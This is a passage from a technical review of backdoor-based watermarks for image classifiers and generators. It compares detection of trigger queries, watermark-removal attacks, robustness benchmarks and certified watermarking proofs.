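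Hitaj and Mancini conclude that fewer than 10% of trigger queries would get past the detector. They infer this from its accuracy, which also counts normal pictures and so doesn't show how many triggers it misses. On a balanced test set, a detector would be 93% accurate if it missed 14% of triggers and flagged no photographs, or if it caught every trigger and flagged 14% of photographs. Hitaj and Mancini also trained the detector on the type of picture the owner used, so they assume a thief who knows the watermarking method.

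The same paper also tests a service that needs no detector. Several models stolen from different owners vote on each query, and the others usually outvote the one trained to respond to the trigger. On average, each owner got 25.5% of the expected answers with seven digit-recognition models and 34% with three. Hitaj and Mancini count both results as successful evasion, although both exceed the 20% threshold that Guo and colleagues later used for ten classes. However, each owner had only ten trigger queries, and an unmarked model would match three or more by chance about 7% of the time.

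### A detector that needs no sample triggers

Namba and Sakuma (2019), in *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting*, removed the need to know the type of query. Their detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. An autoencoder trained only on normal pictures should rebuild other pictures less well. For CIFAR-10, 5,000 normal pictures were enough to train it. If A(x) is the rebuilt version of picture x, the service computes two quantities:

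- the reconstruction loss, ‖x − A(x)‖²
- the Jensen-Shannon divergence between f(x) and f(A(x)), which measures how much the model's class probabilities change when it sees the rebuilt picture

The detector flags a picture if either of its two test scores exceeds its cut-off. Namba and Sakuma set each cut-off so that 95% of normal pictures score below it, and the two tests together therefore flag between 5% and 10% of normal pictures. The table gives the share of trigger queries the tests flagged.

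| Trigger query | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Traffic signs (GTSRB) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal picture with "test" in grey | 100% | 14% | 98% | 92% |
| Normal picture with "test" in blue | Not tested | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Normal picture with random noise | 49% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Perturbation query | 23% | 3% | 100% | 47% |
| Picture from an unrelated collection | 28% | 12% | 27% | 4% |

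On traffic signs, changing the colour of the word from grey to blue raised the detection rate from 14% to 95%. A single detection rate for all "content queries" would not show this difference.

The unrelated pictures for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 showed handwriting. The detector missed most of them, probably because a pale stroke on a black background is easy to reconstruct. On CIFAR-100, it flagged them no more often than normal pictures.

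This service classifies a rebuilt version of each flagged picture instead of giving a random answer. Writing or noise has often faded in the rebuilt version. On CIFAR-10, the WSR for rebuilt triggers was 7% for the grey word and 1% for noise, but still 100% for the handwritten triggers. The whole procedure lowered accuracy on normal pictures by about 2 to 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2 to 5 on CIFAR-100.

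### The comparison across 55 models

Lee and colleagues ran the broadest of these experiments and also tested several attacks on the model itself. They watermarked models with 11 schemes on five picture collections, which gave 55 models. They then trained a separate autoencoder for each class, using half of the test pictures. When a query arrives, the stolen model assigns it to a class, and the autoencoder for that class rebuilds the picture. The service treats the picture as normal only if three measures of the difference between the original and the rebuilt version are all below their cut-offs.

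Lee and colleagues count a model as vulnerable if the detector is at least 85% accurate on their balanced test set. By this criterion, 38 of the 55 models were vulnerable. The table shows the detector's accuracy for six of the 11 schemes. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Trigger query | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation query | 99.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 93.5% | 91.0% |
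| Normal picture with noise | 98.4% | 97.8% | 99.6% | 90.2% | 90.3% |
| Normal picture with added content | 98.3% | 97.6% | 98.6% | 79.6% | 89.2% |
| Abstract picture | 99.5% | 87.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% | 81.0% |
| Picture from an unrelated collection | 98.3% | 97.9% | 49.7% | 39.4% | 86.7% |
| Normal picture with a false label | 62.5% | 85.5% | 78.0% | 55.5% | 82.0% |

An out-of-distribution query can still be hard to detect, because the term describes how a picture relates to the model's task, while the detector measures how well an autoencoder can rebuild the picture. Handwritten digits all look much alike, so an autoencoder trained on them can rebuild little else, and the detector catches unrelated pictures 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, detection falls to chance, probably because an autoencoder that has learned to rebuild the dataset's many colours, shapes and backgrounds can also rebuild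 pictures of other things.

The detector recognised perturbation queries with at least 91% accuracy on every collection, even though people can hardly see the change and the expected answer is the correct one. The change alters every pixel in a way not seen in normal pictures, and an autoencoder tends to smooth it out, which increases the measured difference.

The two studies report very different detection rates for some triggers. On handwritten digits, Namba and Sakuma detected 23% of perturbation queries, while Lee and colleagues' detector was 99.5% accurate, which means it caught at least 99% of them. The perturbations may have differed in strength, and the detectors were different. Namba and Sakuma used one autoencoder for the whole collection, while Lee and colleagues used one per class. A low detection rate may therefore only mean that the detector was weak.

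### From detection accuracy to WSR

An owner needs to know how many expected answers will still come back, which detection accuracy does not show directly. Let c be the share of trigger queries that the service catches and a the share of normal pictures it flags by mistake. On a balanced test set:

accuracy = (c + 1 − a) / 2

Suppose the model gives the expected answer to every trigger that gets through, and the service picks one of k classes at random for those it catches. Then:

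WSR = (1 − c) + c/k

With almost no false alarms, 85% accuracy means that c is about 0.70. On a ten-class task, the owner gets the expected answer to the 30% of triggers that pass and to another 7% by luck, so the WSR is 37%. This is well above a threshold of 20%, so the owner could still identify a model that Lee and colleagues count as vulnerable. If the service always chose a class other than the model's usual answer, the WSR would be 30%, still above the threshold.

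To bring the WSR down to 20%, the service has to catch about 89% of triggers, which corresponds to an accuracy of 94.4% if it raises no false alarms. Sixteen of the ten-class models (MNIST and CIFAR-10) reached the 85% criterion, and 14 of these also reached 94.4%, so the choice of criterion makes no difference for most of them. When Lee and colleagues test attacks on the model itself, they require a much higher WSR of 80% for an ownership claim. By that rule, a service would only have to catch a little over 22% of triggers, an accuracy of about 61%.

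The assumption of almost no false alarms does not always hold. Lee and colleagues set the cut-offs to flag at most 0.1% of the pictures used to train the autoencoders, but the detector can flag a larger share of new pictures. For unrelated pictures on TinyImageNet, its accuracy was 39.4%, which means it flagged at least 21% of normal pictures even if it caught no triggers. Each autoencoder for that collection trained on only about 25 pictures.

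### When trigger queries are rare

A balanced test gives triggers and normal pictures equal weight, but a real service may receive a hundred queries from an owner among a million from customers. Consider two detectors with the same balanced accuracy of 92.5%:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers caught | 85% | 90% |
| Normal pictures flagged | 0% | 5% |
| WSR on a ten-class task | 23.5% | 19% |
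| Triggers flagged, out of 100 | 85 | 90 |
| Normal queries flagged, out of about 1,000,000 | 0 | About 50,000 |

More than 99.8% of detector B's alarms are false. This does not make it useless to the thief, who has no need to be right about any particular query and only has to keep customers satisfied. If p is the model's accuracy on normal pictures and flagged pictures are of average difficulty, random answers cost:

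accuracy loss = a × (p − 1/k)

For a ten-class model with p = 93%, detector B lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points. That is within the five-point limit that Lukas and colleagues set for a successful attack, and the WSR is just below a 20% threshold. A false-alarm rate above 6% would push the accuracy loss over the five-point limit.

Lee and colleagues write that high detection accuracy lets a thief lower the WSR without losing accuracy on normal pictures. Balanced accuracy alone cannot support this claim, because at 85% the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from zero to 30%. A rate of 30% would lower the same model's accuracy on normal pictures by about 25 points. Test results therefore have to include both the share of triggers caught and the share of normal pictures flagged.

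Namba and Sakuma point out that an owner's queries may be mixed with many regular ones, so rebuilding every picture would degrade the service. They therefore rebuild only the flagged pictures. This also makes false alarms less harmful than returning random answers would, because the model often still recognises a rebuilt photograph, while a random answer is nearly always wrong.

### Normal pictures as triggers

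Namba and Sakuma designed a watermark to evade their own detector, using 30 unaltered training pictures with false labels. For example, the model learns to label one photograph of a dog "cat", while it still recognises other dogs. The service receives only the picture, which comes from the same source as the normal ones, so the researchers call such triggers "perfectly indistinguishable" from training pictures.

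Lee and colleagues found that only this one of the 11 schemes resisted detection, and they give the same reason. But their detector did better than guessing on all five collections. On traffic signs it reached 85.5%, which by the formula above means it flagged triggers 71 percentage points more often than normal pictures. The pictures themselves contain no clue, so the detector probably relied on the model's answer. When the model calls a dog "cat", the service passes the photograph to the autoencoder for cats, which rebuilds it badly. Triggers that are normal pictures are therefore easier to detect when a filter also checks whether the answer fits the picture.

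Li, Wang and Zhu (2022), in *Solving the Capsulation Attack Against Backdoor-Based Deep Neural Network Watermarks*, made normal-looking triggers a general requirement. Their "capsulation attack" encloses the stolen model in a filter that gives false labels to suspected triggers. They assume that the thief knows how the owner makes triggers, because the owner has to publish the method to convince a third party. If the method were secret, nobody could tell genuine triggers from odd inputs found by searching an innocent model. But a thief can use the published method to make sample triggers and train a filter on them. Once the owner has revealed the actual triggers in a dispute, the thief can block them with a simple list.

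For less obvious triggers, Li and colleagues describe the filter with Bayes' rule:

P(trigger | x) = P(x | trigger) · p / [P(x | trigger) · p + P(x | normal) · (1 − p)]

Here p is the share of trigger queries in the traffic. Suppose a picture is 100 times as likely to occur among triggers as among normal queries. The probability that it is a trigger is 99% if half of all queries are triggers, but only 1% if one query in 10,000 is. The formula accounts for how rare triggers are, but the filters in the experiments were trained on equal numbers of triggers and normal pictures, from 50 to 500 of each.

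To compare watermarks, the researchers define a score:

CAScore = 2 × (1 − AUC of the best filter)

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the filter rates a random trigger as more suspicious than a random normal picture. A score of 0 means that some filter separates the two perfectly, and a score of 1 means that no filter does better than guessing. Since nobody can try every filter, a measured score is an upper bound. With four simple classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the bound was 0.00 for noise and for visible stamps, 0.06 for faint perturbations and 0.08 for pixel values outside the normal range.

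Unlike balanced accuracy, AUC does not depend on the mix of queries or the choice of cut-off. But it averages over all false-alarm rates, including those too high for a usable service. A score of 0.08 corresponds to an AUC of 0.96, which does not determine how many triggers the filter catches if it may flag only one normal picture in a thousand.

### The scheme of Li and colleagues and its costs

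Li and colleagues argue that a filter can do better than guessing unless triggers have exactly the same distribution as normal data. Their scheme therefore uses unaltered training pictures, as Namba and Sakuma's did, but the owner cannot freely choose their labels. A hash function, which turns any input into a short code that nobody can reverse, gives each picture a code. The owner's secret key and the codes of the preceding pictures then determine each label. The owner publishes evidence of the key and the whole set in advance. With C classes, an innocent model has a C⁻ᴺ chance of matching the labels of all N pictures.

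In this version of the scheme, the owner submits the triggers in random order and reveals the correct order only after the service has answered. Otherwise, a thief who knew the key could compute the expected label for each incoming picture and flag the picture if the model's label matched it.

The bound on the score was 0.99. This mostly follows from how the triggers were constructed, since a filter given only pictures cannot separate one random sample of training pictures from another. Unlike the detector of Lee and colleagues, none of the four classifiers used the model's answer. Li, Wang and Zhu added a third picture collection in the published version, *Measure and Countermeasure of the Capsulation Attack*, and again found that the triggers survived the filter.

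The false labels reduce accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, models with 100 triggers were 92.5% accurate, about the same as models with the four other watermarks. Removal is a greater concern. In preliminary tests, Namba and Sakuma found that pruning (deleting small parameters) or further training could instantly erase a watermark made of falsely labelled normal pictures. They therefore made the model rely on its largest parameters, but Lee and colleagues still reduced that watermark's WSR to 6% or less with further training. On two of the five collections, this also lowered the model's accuracy by more than five points. Li and colleagues do not add a protection like Namba and Sakuma's.

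Li and colleagues also describe a fraud that their scheme cannot prevent. One accomplice publishes evidence for a set of triggers without owning any model. The other steals a company's model and runs it behind a filter that gives the published answers to exactly those triggers. When the company complains, the first accomplice points to the earlier date of the published evidence and claims to be the owner. They conclude that no scheme can combine black-box verification, a public method and dates that settle who came first.

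### A test from 2025

Much recent work concentrates on watermark removal. Qiu and colleagues, for instance, assume a thief who changes the parameters of an openly released model. But *DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025; accepted for AAAI 2026) includes a test of query detection and reports the quantities that balanced accuracy does not show.

The watermark is meant to survive when a thief trains a new model on the original model's answers. Each trigger combines four normal pictures, shrunk and taken from different classes, and the expected answer is a class that an unmarked model is very unlikely to give. The researchers tried two standard methods for finding unusual data. Local outlier factor compares how crowded the data is around a point with how crowded it is around the point's neighbours, and isolation forest measures how quickly random splits separate a point from the rest.

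| Marked model | Detector | Triggers caught | Normal pictures flagged | WSR afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | Local outlier factor | 37.1% | 0.2% | 66.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Isolation forest | 6.6% | 0.2% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Local outlier factor | 17.1% | 0.3% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Isolation forest | 0.02% | 0.8% | 99.98% |

The measured WSRs agree with the conversion formula, which predicts 66.6% for the first row and 84.6% for the third. All the measured rates are far above the paper's 20% threshold. On CIFAR-10, isolation forest flagged normal pictures more often than triggers.

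Both detectors are general-purpose methods that use no information about how the owner made the triggers. A thief who knew the design could train a filter to detect four small pictures joined together, which a person would notice at once. Yang and colleagues also tested four adaptive attacks, in which the thief tries to remove the watermark or guess which classes it combines, but none of these attacks filters queries.

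## Benchmarks that run many attacks, and mathematical guarantees

Most papers on ownership watermarks test a new scheme against only a few attacks that its designers chose, so the results cannot be used to rank schemes. Suppose watermark A survives further training but a filter can recognise its queries, while watermark B evades the filter but disappears under further training. A study that tests only one of these attacks will rank first whichever watermark survives it.

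To check how common this problem is, Lee and colleagues took 11 published schemes and counted how many of six attacks the designers of each had run. All six attacks already existed when the schemes came out, but for ten of the 11 the designers had run three or fewer. Designers had tested eight schemes against further training and eight against pruning, but only three against query detection and one against extraction, in which the thief trains a new model on the stolen model's answers.

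That scheme, the "entangled" watermark of Jia and colleagues, was also the exception in the overall count, with five attacks out of six. It trains the network to process trigger queries and normal pictures in similar ways, so that removing the watermark should also damage the model's performance on normal pictures.

### A benchmark of 55 marked models

Lee and colleagues ran all six attacks on the same 55 marked models they used to test query detection. The thief has the model file and half of the test pictures but none of the original training data.

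Further training, extraction and pruning each come in two versions. In the non-adaptive version, the thief knows that the model carries a watermark but not which scheme the owner used. In the adaptive version, the thief knows how the owner makes trigger queries but doesn't have the queries themselves, so the thief trains a network to generate imitations and uses them to target the watermark. Lee and colleagues consider the adaptive version a fair test because an insider could leak the owner's method.

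An attack may lower a model's accuracy by at most five percentage points, as in the survey by Lukas and colleagues. Lee and colleagues found it hard to say how low the WSR must fall before an ownership claim fails, so they report results for thresholds from 10% to 80%. Ten more passes of training broke the watermark in 19 of the 55 models if a WSR of 10% is enough to prove ownership, and in 36 if the owner needs 80%. Extraction broke 16 and 26 at the same two thresholds.

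The table gives the WSR on CIFAR-10 after each attack, in per cent, for six of the 11 schemes.

| Trigger query | Further training | Adaptive further training | Extraction | Adaptive extraction | Pruning | Adaptive pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation query | 24 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 100 | 97 |
| Normal picture with added content | 25 | 27 | 2 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Normal picture with noise | 99 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 100 | 100 |
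| Abstract picture | 60 | 54 | 24 | 27 | 100 | 97 |
| Picture from an unrelated collection | 99 | 17 | 95 | 9 | 100 | 91 |
| Normal picture with a false label | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 100 | 98 |

Pruning had almost no effect on these watermarks, but extraction removed most of them. Designers had tested eight of the 11 schemes against pruning and had rarely tried extraction. Pruning tests alone would have given a perfect result for all six.

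Whether abstract pictures pass depends on the threshold. Their WSR after further training is 60%, which is below a threshold of 80% but three times the 20% that Guo and colleagues require on CIFAR-10.

### Unrelated pictures against an adaptive thief

Pictures from an unrelated collection were the only type to survive ordinary further training on all five collections. The adaptive version changed this result.

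| WSR of unrelated pictures | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After further training | 99% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 93% |
| After adaptive further training | 33% | 100% | 17% | 16% | 0% |

With a threshold of 80% and the five-point cap on accuracy loss, the adaptive attack broke three of these five models. It also removed the CIFAR-100 model's watermark, but that model lost too much accuracy for the attack to count as a success. The traffic-sign model (GTSRB) kept its watermark at first. When Lee and colleagues left out some extra pictures they had added to preserve accuracy, its WSR fell to zero without any loss of accuracy. They therefore count this model as vulnerable too, although their main table shows it as withstanding the attack.

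Ordinary further training may have failed against unrelated pictures and pictures with noise because these trigger queries lie relatively far from the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues found that they lay farther from it than the queries of the two schemes that further training removed most easily. Both types also use a single expected answer for all queries, which probably lets the network learn a general rule instead of many separate exceptions. Such a rule takes more training to disturb, but imitations of the queries can disturb it directly.

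Knowing the watermarking method did not always help the thief remove the watermark. On traffic signs with added content, the WSR was 0.4% after ordinary further training but 54% after the adaptive version. The imitation network reproduced noise well but not a written mark, so its output was a poor approximation of the watermark. A designer who runs only the adaptive attack could overestimate a watermark's robustness. By the 80% rule, the adaptive version of further training broke 39 models, and 42 failed against at least one version.

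### Problems with the totals

Every scheme failed against at least two non-adaptive and two adaptive attacks on some collection. Five or six of the 11 schemes (the paper gives both numbers) failed against an attack that their own designers had already tried, probably with weaker settings. Unrelated pictures did best against the nine attacks, which were six basic attacks and three adaptive versions. On the collection where unrelated pictures did worst, five of the nine attacks succeeded, compared with all nine for abstract pictures.

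These totals depend on both the watermarks and the scoring rules. Extraction on CIFAR-100 left a WSR of 1% for added content and 2% for abstract pictures, but neither attack counts as a success because the new models lost more than five points of accuracy. Lee and colleagues point out that, for this reason, models with many classes look robust in their tests. A thief with more data might train an accurate copy that still lacks the watermark.

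The 80% threshold creates the opposite problem for the entangled watermark. Before any attack, its WSR was 16% on CIFAR-10, 61% on TinyImageNet and 63% on CIFAR-100. These three models are among the seven counted as broken by pruning, although pruning hardly changed their WSR.

Lee and colleagues recommend that owners use one expected answer for all queries and take the queries from the same source as the normal training pictures. Their results support using one answer. Taking queries from the same source makes them harder to detect, but the scheme that follows this advice most closely, which uses normal pictures with false labels, did not survive ordinary further training.

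In the two remaining attacks, the thief claims to be the owner instead of trying to hide the owner's watermark. To support the claim, the thief either trains a second watermark into the copy or searches for inputs that the copy already answers in some chosen way. Lee and colleagues argue that a judge could settle such a dispute by asking both parties for a working model without any watermark, which only the real owner should have. They therefore tested these attacks on copies from which extraction had already removed the owner's watermark. When the thief added a second watermark, that watermark's WSR was clearly higher than the owner's on 24 of the 55 models. The judge's test assumes that the owner has kept an unmarked version. An owner who adds trigger queries from the start of training, as some schemes do, would have to train one separately.

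### Letting each side choose its settings

A watermark can fail because the owner used a patch that was too small or noise that was too faint, so one failure does not prove that the whole scheme is weak. Lukas and colleagues therefore test several settings for every scheme and every attack. Their benchmark, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022, covers 11 schemes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

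Seven of these schemes train a trigger set into the model. Another three place a message in the model's parameters or internal activity, which the owner can read only with access to the model. The last, DAWN, leaves the model unmarked. Instead, the live service gives false answers to a small share of queries and records them.

The attacks fall into three categories:

- **Input preprocessing** is their name for input transformations.
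- **Model modification** changes the parameters of the copy, for example by further training or pruning.
- **Model extraction** trains a new model on the answers of the marked one.

The thief has a third of the training pictures for model modification, and all of them but without their labels for most extraction attacks.

For every pair of settings, the researchers calculate a payoff V. It equals the accuracy of the thief's model if the attack removes the watermark within the five-point limit, and zero otherwise. The owner chooses a setting i to make the payoff small, and the thief chooses a setting j to make it large:

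result = min over i of max over j of V(i, j)

For example, the owner of a CIFAR-10 model can choose a white square 8 or 16 pixels wide. Suppose the best successful attack leaves the thief with 93% accuracy against the small square and 90% against the large one. The owner picks the large square, and the benchmark uses the 90% result. The scheme is robust only if some setting gives the thief a payoff of zero for every attack.

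Lukas and colleagues describe the outcome as a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone. The formula does not guarantee one, because it effectively lets the thief respond to the owner's setting, and the owner might then prefer a different setting against that attack. This favours the thief, which makes the test demanding for a watermark to pass.

### What input transformations did in this benchmark

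The seven types of input preprocessing are added noise, blurring, flipping, JPEG compression, two methods that reduce the number of colour levels, and one that rebuilds each picture with an autoencoder. They often lowered the WSR but seldom brought it below the threshold, which Lukas and colleagues set from measurements on unmarked models.

The researchers report that blurring and rebuilding pictures removed two watermarks on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. One watermark uses the abstract pictures of Adi and colleagues, and the other uses normal pictures with noise. On ImageNet they tested only blurring, because they knew of no autoencoder that could rebuild its pictures accurately. Their results for one kind of blur, a Gaussian filter, were different. It removed only perturbation queries, and only on CIFAR-10.

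Two more schemes, DeepSigns and DAWN, are listed as failing under input preprocessing, but the changed pictures did not cause either failure. DeepSigns stores its message in the activity of the network's hidden units. The benchmark always reorders these units before an attack, because reordering is easy and leaves the model's answers unchanged, and this alone destroys the message. DAWN's false answers exist only in the owner's service. The thief has to extract a model before altering its inputs, and the extraction already removes the watermark.

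Input transformations did much less damage in the benchmark by Lukas and colleagues than in the experiment by Guo and colleagues, but the benchmark did not include shifting, rotation or warping. It therefore provides evidence about blur, noise and compression, but does not show how well a patch works when a service moves it.

### No winner among schemes or attacks

None of the 11 schemes withstood every attack. On CIFAR-10, the thief could remove each watermark while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. On ImageNet, the loss was up to two points, or three for the entangled watermark. Model modification removed every watermark except the entangled one on ImageNet, and extraction removed nearly all of them on both datasets.

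The most effective single attack was transfer learning, a form of extraction that starts from a model trained for another task. Lukas and colleagues write that it removed every watermark on CIFAR-10, but their table shows that DAWN survived. On ImageNet, it failed to remove two watermarks, one that uses normal pictures with noise and Blackmarks, which encodes a message in perturbed pictures. So no single attack removed all 11 watermarks on either collection. Combining transfer learning with label smoothing, which makes the training labels less certain, removed all 11 on both.

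Access to suitable pictures limited the thief more than computing costs did. At the prices the researchers quote, transfer learning on ImageNet cost about $10 and training from scratch about $43. But the attack on ImageNet needed at least 500,000 suitable unlabelled pictures, compared with about 5,000 on CIFAR-10. When the pictures came from a different source, nearly all watermarks survived extraction on CIFAR-10, and the researchers could not train an accurate copy on ImageNet.

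The benchmark also showed that some patch watermarks left the marked model unable to recognize one entire class. Average accuracy can hide this problem. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, losing one lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. Lukas and colleagues therefore recommend that designers report accuracy for each class.

### Bringing a lost watermark back

Both benchmarks measure the WSR once, at the end of an attack. Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, asked whether a faded watermark can return. They trained watermarked CIFAR-10 models further on new pictures, then trained them again on the original pictures without any trigger queries.

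They compared five ways of training a watermark into a model, each with four kinds of trigger: noise, written text, unrelated pictures of house numbers and small perturbations. Their perturbation queries had arbitrary expected answers, unlike those of Le Merrer and colleagues. They used a ResNet and a vision transformer, a newer image classifier that divides each picture into small patches and relates them to one another.

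No training method was consistently the best after further training. But many watermarks returned when the models were trained on the original pictures again, and the WSR of pictures with noise rose to as much as 100%. Watermarks that used unrelated pictures recovered most clearly. Those that used text written on pictures recovered least and sometimes weakened further, perhaps because most of each picture resembles the normal training data.

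Ngo and colleagues explain the recovery by comparing training to a descent into a valley. The marked model sits at a low point where it answers both normal pictures and trigger queries correctly. Mild further training moves it up the side of the valley, and retraining on the original pictures brings it back down. Training with larger steps can push it into another valley, which makes recovery erratic. A model made by extraction starts somewhere else, and retraining did not restore its watermark.

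An owner could use this only if they could retrain the suspect model, either through a service that lets customers train it further or through a neutral party with a copy. Ngo and colleagues argue that a high WSR after retraining would be good evidence because only a model that once carried the watermark should recover it. They do not report the obvious control of retraining unmarked models on the same pictures. In some tests the WSR also swung between high and low values, so the parties would have to agree in advance when to measure it.

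The study also helps resolve a disagreement about whether extraction removes a watermark made with unrelated pictures. On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues found that this watermark kept a WSR of 95% after ordinary extraction, while Lukas and colleagues found that extraction removed it. Ngo and colleagues measured 18% for a ResNet with the basic training method. One likely reason for the difference is that Lukas and Ngo had the thief use the original training pictures, while Lee's thief used mostly pictures from CIFAR-100. A marked model may give its trigger answer to some of these unfamiliar pictures, which would pass the watermark to the new model. On traffic signs, Lee and colleagues also found that the extra pictures protected the watermark from the adaptive attack.

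### Robustness tests in a standard

A shared list of tests would make new schemes easier to compare. The standards organisation MPAI has published one as part of its work on neural network watermarking. It specifies five changes to a marked model:

- adding random noise to the parameters, at seven strengths
- continuing the training for one to ten passes
- storing the parameters with fewer bits, from 16 down to 2
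- pruning 10% to 90% of the parameters
- adding further watermarks on top of the first

MPAI counts a trigger-set watermark as retrieved if the owner gets more than 40% of the expected answers. It applied all the tests except adding watermarks to two small image classifiers, using a trigger set of unrelated pictures with random expected answers. Both models still had a WSR of 100% after ten more training passes. In the smaller one, the WSR fell to 54% when each parameter had 4 bits and to 30% when half the parameters were removed. Several of the harshest settings gave a WSR below the 40% threshold, although MPAI describes the watermark as successfully retrieved throughout. Those settings also badly damaged the models, so a thief would gain little from using them.

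MPAI's five tests are weaker than the two research benchmarks. MPAI resumes the original training for ten passes. Lee and colleagues also trained for ten passes, but on new pictures, and the WSR of abstract pictures on CIFAR-10 fell to 60%. Ten passes of further training can therefore be a much easier or harder test, depending on the data and the size of the training steps. MPAI also includes no adaptive or extraction attacks, and none of its tests alters or filters a query, so a watermark could pass all five and still fail when a service shifts each picture by three pixels.

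### From upper bounds to lower bounds

Testing a watermark against a list of attacks can only give an upper bound on its robustness. A successful attack can lower that bound, and even if every attack on the list fails, a better one may still exist. A certificate gives a lower bound, through a mathematical proof that no change smaller than a stated size can push the WSR below a stated value. The proof also covers changes that nobody has thought of yet.

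Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, give such a proof for changes to a model's parameters. Let θ stand for all the parameters and f(θ) for the model's WSR on a fixed trigger set. The owner makes many copies of the model, adds random noise of standard deviation σ to the parameters of each copy, and measures each copy's WSR. Let h₅₀(θ) be the median of these values. The guarantee is

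h₅₀(θ + δ) ≥ h_q(θ) whenever ‖δ‖₂ < ε, with q = Φ(−ε/σ)

Here δ is the thief's change to the parameters, and ‖δ‖₂ is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and h_q(θ) is the WSR below which a share q of the noisy copies fall.

With σ = 1 and ε = 1, q is about 16%. Suppose the owner makes 10,000 noisy copies of the original model and sorts them from lowest to highest WSR. If the copy 16% of the way up the list has a WSR of 51%, the median WSR for noisy copies of the thief's version will be at least 51% after any change shorter than 1, because moving the centre of the noise by one standard deviation can raise the share of low-scoring copies from 16% to at most 50%. In practice, the owner certifies a slightly lower value to allow for sampling error.

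The table gives the certified WSR on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1.

| Trigger query | Change up to 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal picture with written text | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% | 5% |
| Normal picture with noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47% | 0% |
| Picture from an unrelated collection | 100% | 100% | 97% | 35% | 0% |

The owner reaches these values by adding noise to the parameters while training the watermark, which lowered the model's accuracy from 89.3% to 86.0%. More noise strengthens the guarantee but reduces accuracy further. With σ = 1.2, the certified WSR for written text at a distance of 1.0 rose from 51% to 98%, and accuracy fell to 84.2%.

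### How large a certified change is

A parameter change of length 1 is small compared with the changes a thief makes. On CIFAR-10, the first pass of further training moved the parameters by 2.9 with small training steps and by about 20 with steps ten times as large. Bansal and colleagues estimate that ordinary attacks move the parameters out of the certified region after 0.03 to 0.3 of a pass. The attacks in Lee and colleagues' benchmark lasted ten passes.

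Bansal and colleagues justify the size of the region by looking for the most harmful change of each length. A change of 0.6 in the worst direction lowers the model's accuracy to about 80%, and one of 1.8 lowers it to 8%, no better than guessing. They conclude that certifying beyond 1.8 is pointless. This holds for the worst direction, but further training moves the parameters in directions that preserve accuracy, so a thief can move them ten times as far and still have a useful model.

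Beyond the certified region, only experiments can measure how much this training method helps. After 50 passes of further training on CIFAR-10, the median WSR over noisy copies was still 100%. But with ordinary queries and no added noise, the WSR was 9% to 11%, compared with 14% to 17% for a watermark trained in the usual way. The certified watermark did better when the thief trained the copy on labels from the marked model, with a WSR of 81% against 30%. In a 2025 comparison by Ngo and colleagues, the method was not consistently better than the others.

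The difference between these two ways of measuring the WSR matters in a dispute where the owner can only query a rival service. The certificate applies to the median over noisy copies of the model, and making those copies requires access to the model's parameters. An owner with only query access can still send the trigger queries, but the certificate does not cover the WSR measured from the answers.

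### A certificate for image generators

*Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to models that generate images from text. The paper tests it on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly released model from 2022 that researchers often use for such comparisons.

In their watermark, the owner keeps a private copy of the original generator and uses it as a classifier that decides between two words, "cat" and "dog". The owner then trains the public generator so that this classifier mislabels its pictures, which still look normal to people. To check a suspect model, a verification authority obtains its parameters, makes noisy copies and uses them to generate pictures from an ordinary description, because the watermark has no secret query. The authority counts how often the private classifier gives the owner's chosen answer, and does the same with an unmarked generator. If the suspect's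 share is significantly higher in a statistical test, the authority concludes that the suspect model is a copy.

Qi and colleagues found that further training changes some layers of the generator much more than others, and that the pattern is similar across different sets of pictures. They therefore add more noise to the layers that change most and less to the rest, keeping the total the same. The next table compares this with equal noise in every layer.

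| Noise scale k | Equal noise: verification success | Equal noise: certified radius | Adapted noise: verification success | Adapted noise: certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 81% | 0.81 | 100% | 1.48 |
| 1.2 | 65% | 0.45 | 94% | 1.68 |
| 1.4 | 39% | 0.00 | 85% | 1.43 |

The proof guarantees that the suspect's score stays above the statistical test's threshold within the certified radius. These radii are not comparable with the distances in the CIFAR-10 table. The condition in the proof depends on the radius divided by k, so the radius is measured in multiples of the basic noise level, which Qi and colleagues set to 0.01 and Bansal and colleagues set to 1. For Qi and colleagues, a radius of 1.48 therefore means a total change of very roughly 0.015, spread over all the generator's parameters.

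As with the image classifiers, the watermark survived far more than the proof covers. With noisy copies, and with false claims limited to one in a million, the detection rate stayed above 99% after 2,000 steps of further training on each of four picture collections. It stayed above 96% under a deliberate attack on the parameters with a length limit of 0.8. These results cover only the attacks tested, and a stronger attack could lower the detection rate.

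### Why neither certificate covers altered queries

Both proofs cover only changes to the model's parameters. Bansal and colleagues write the WSR as a function f(X, θ) of the trigger pictures X and the parameters θ, and their guarantee concerns f(X, θ + δ), with X held fixed. A service that blurs or warps each incoming picture with a transformation g produces f(g(X), θ) instead. The certified WSR could therefore be 100% while all the owner's queries to that service fail. The proof also doesn't cover query detection, because the service replaces the model's answer after the model has given it.
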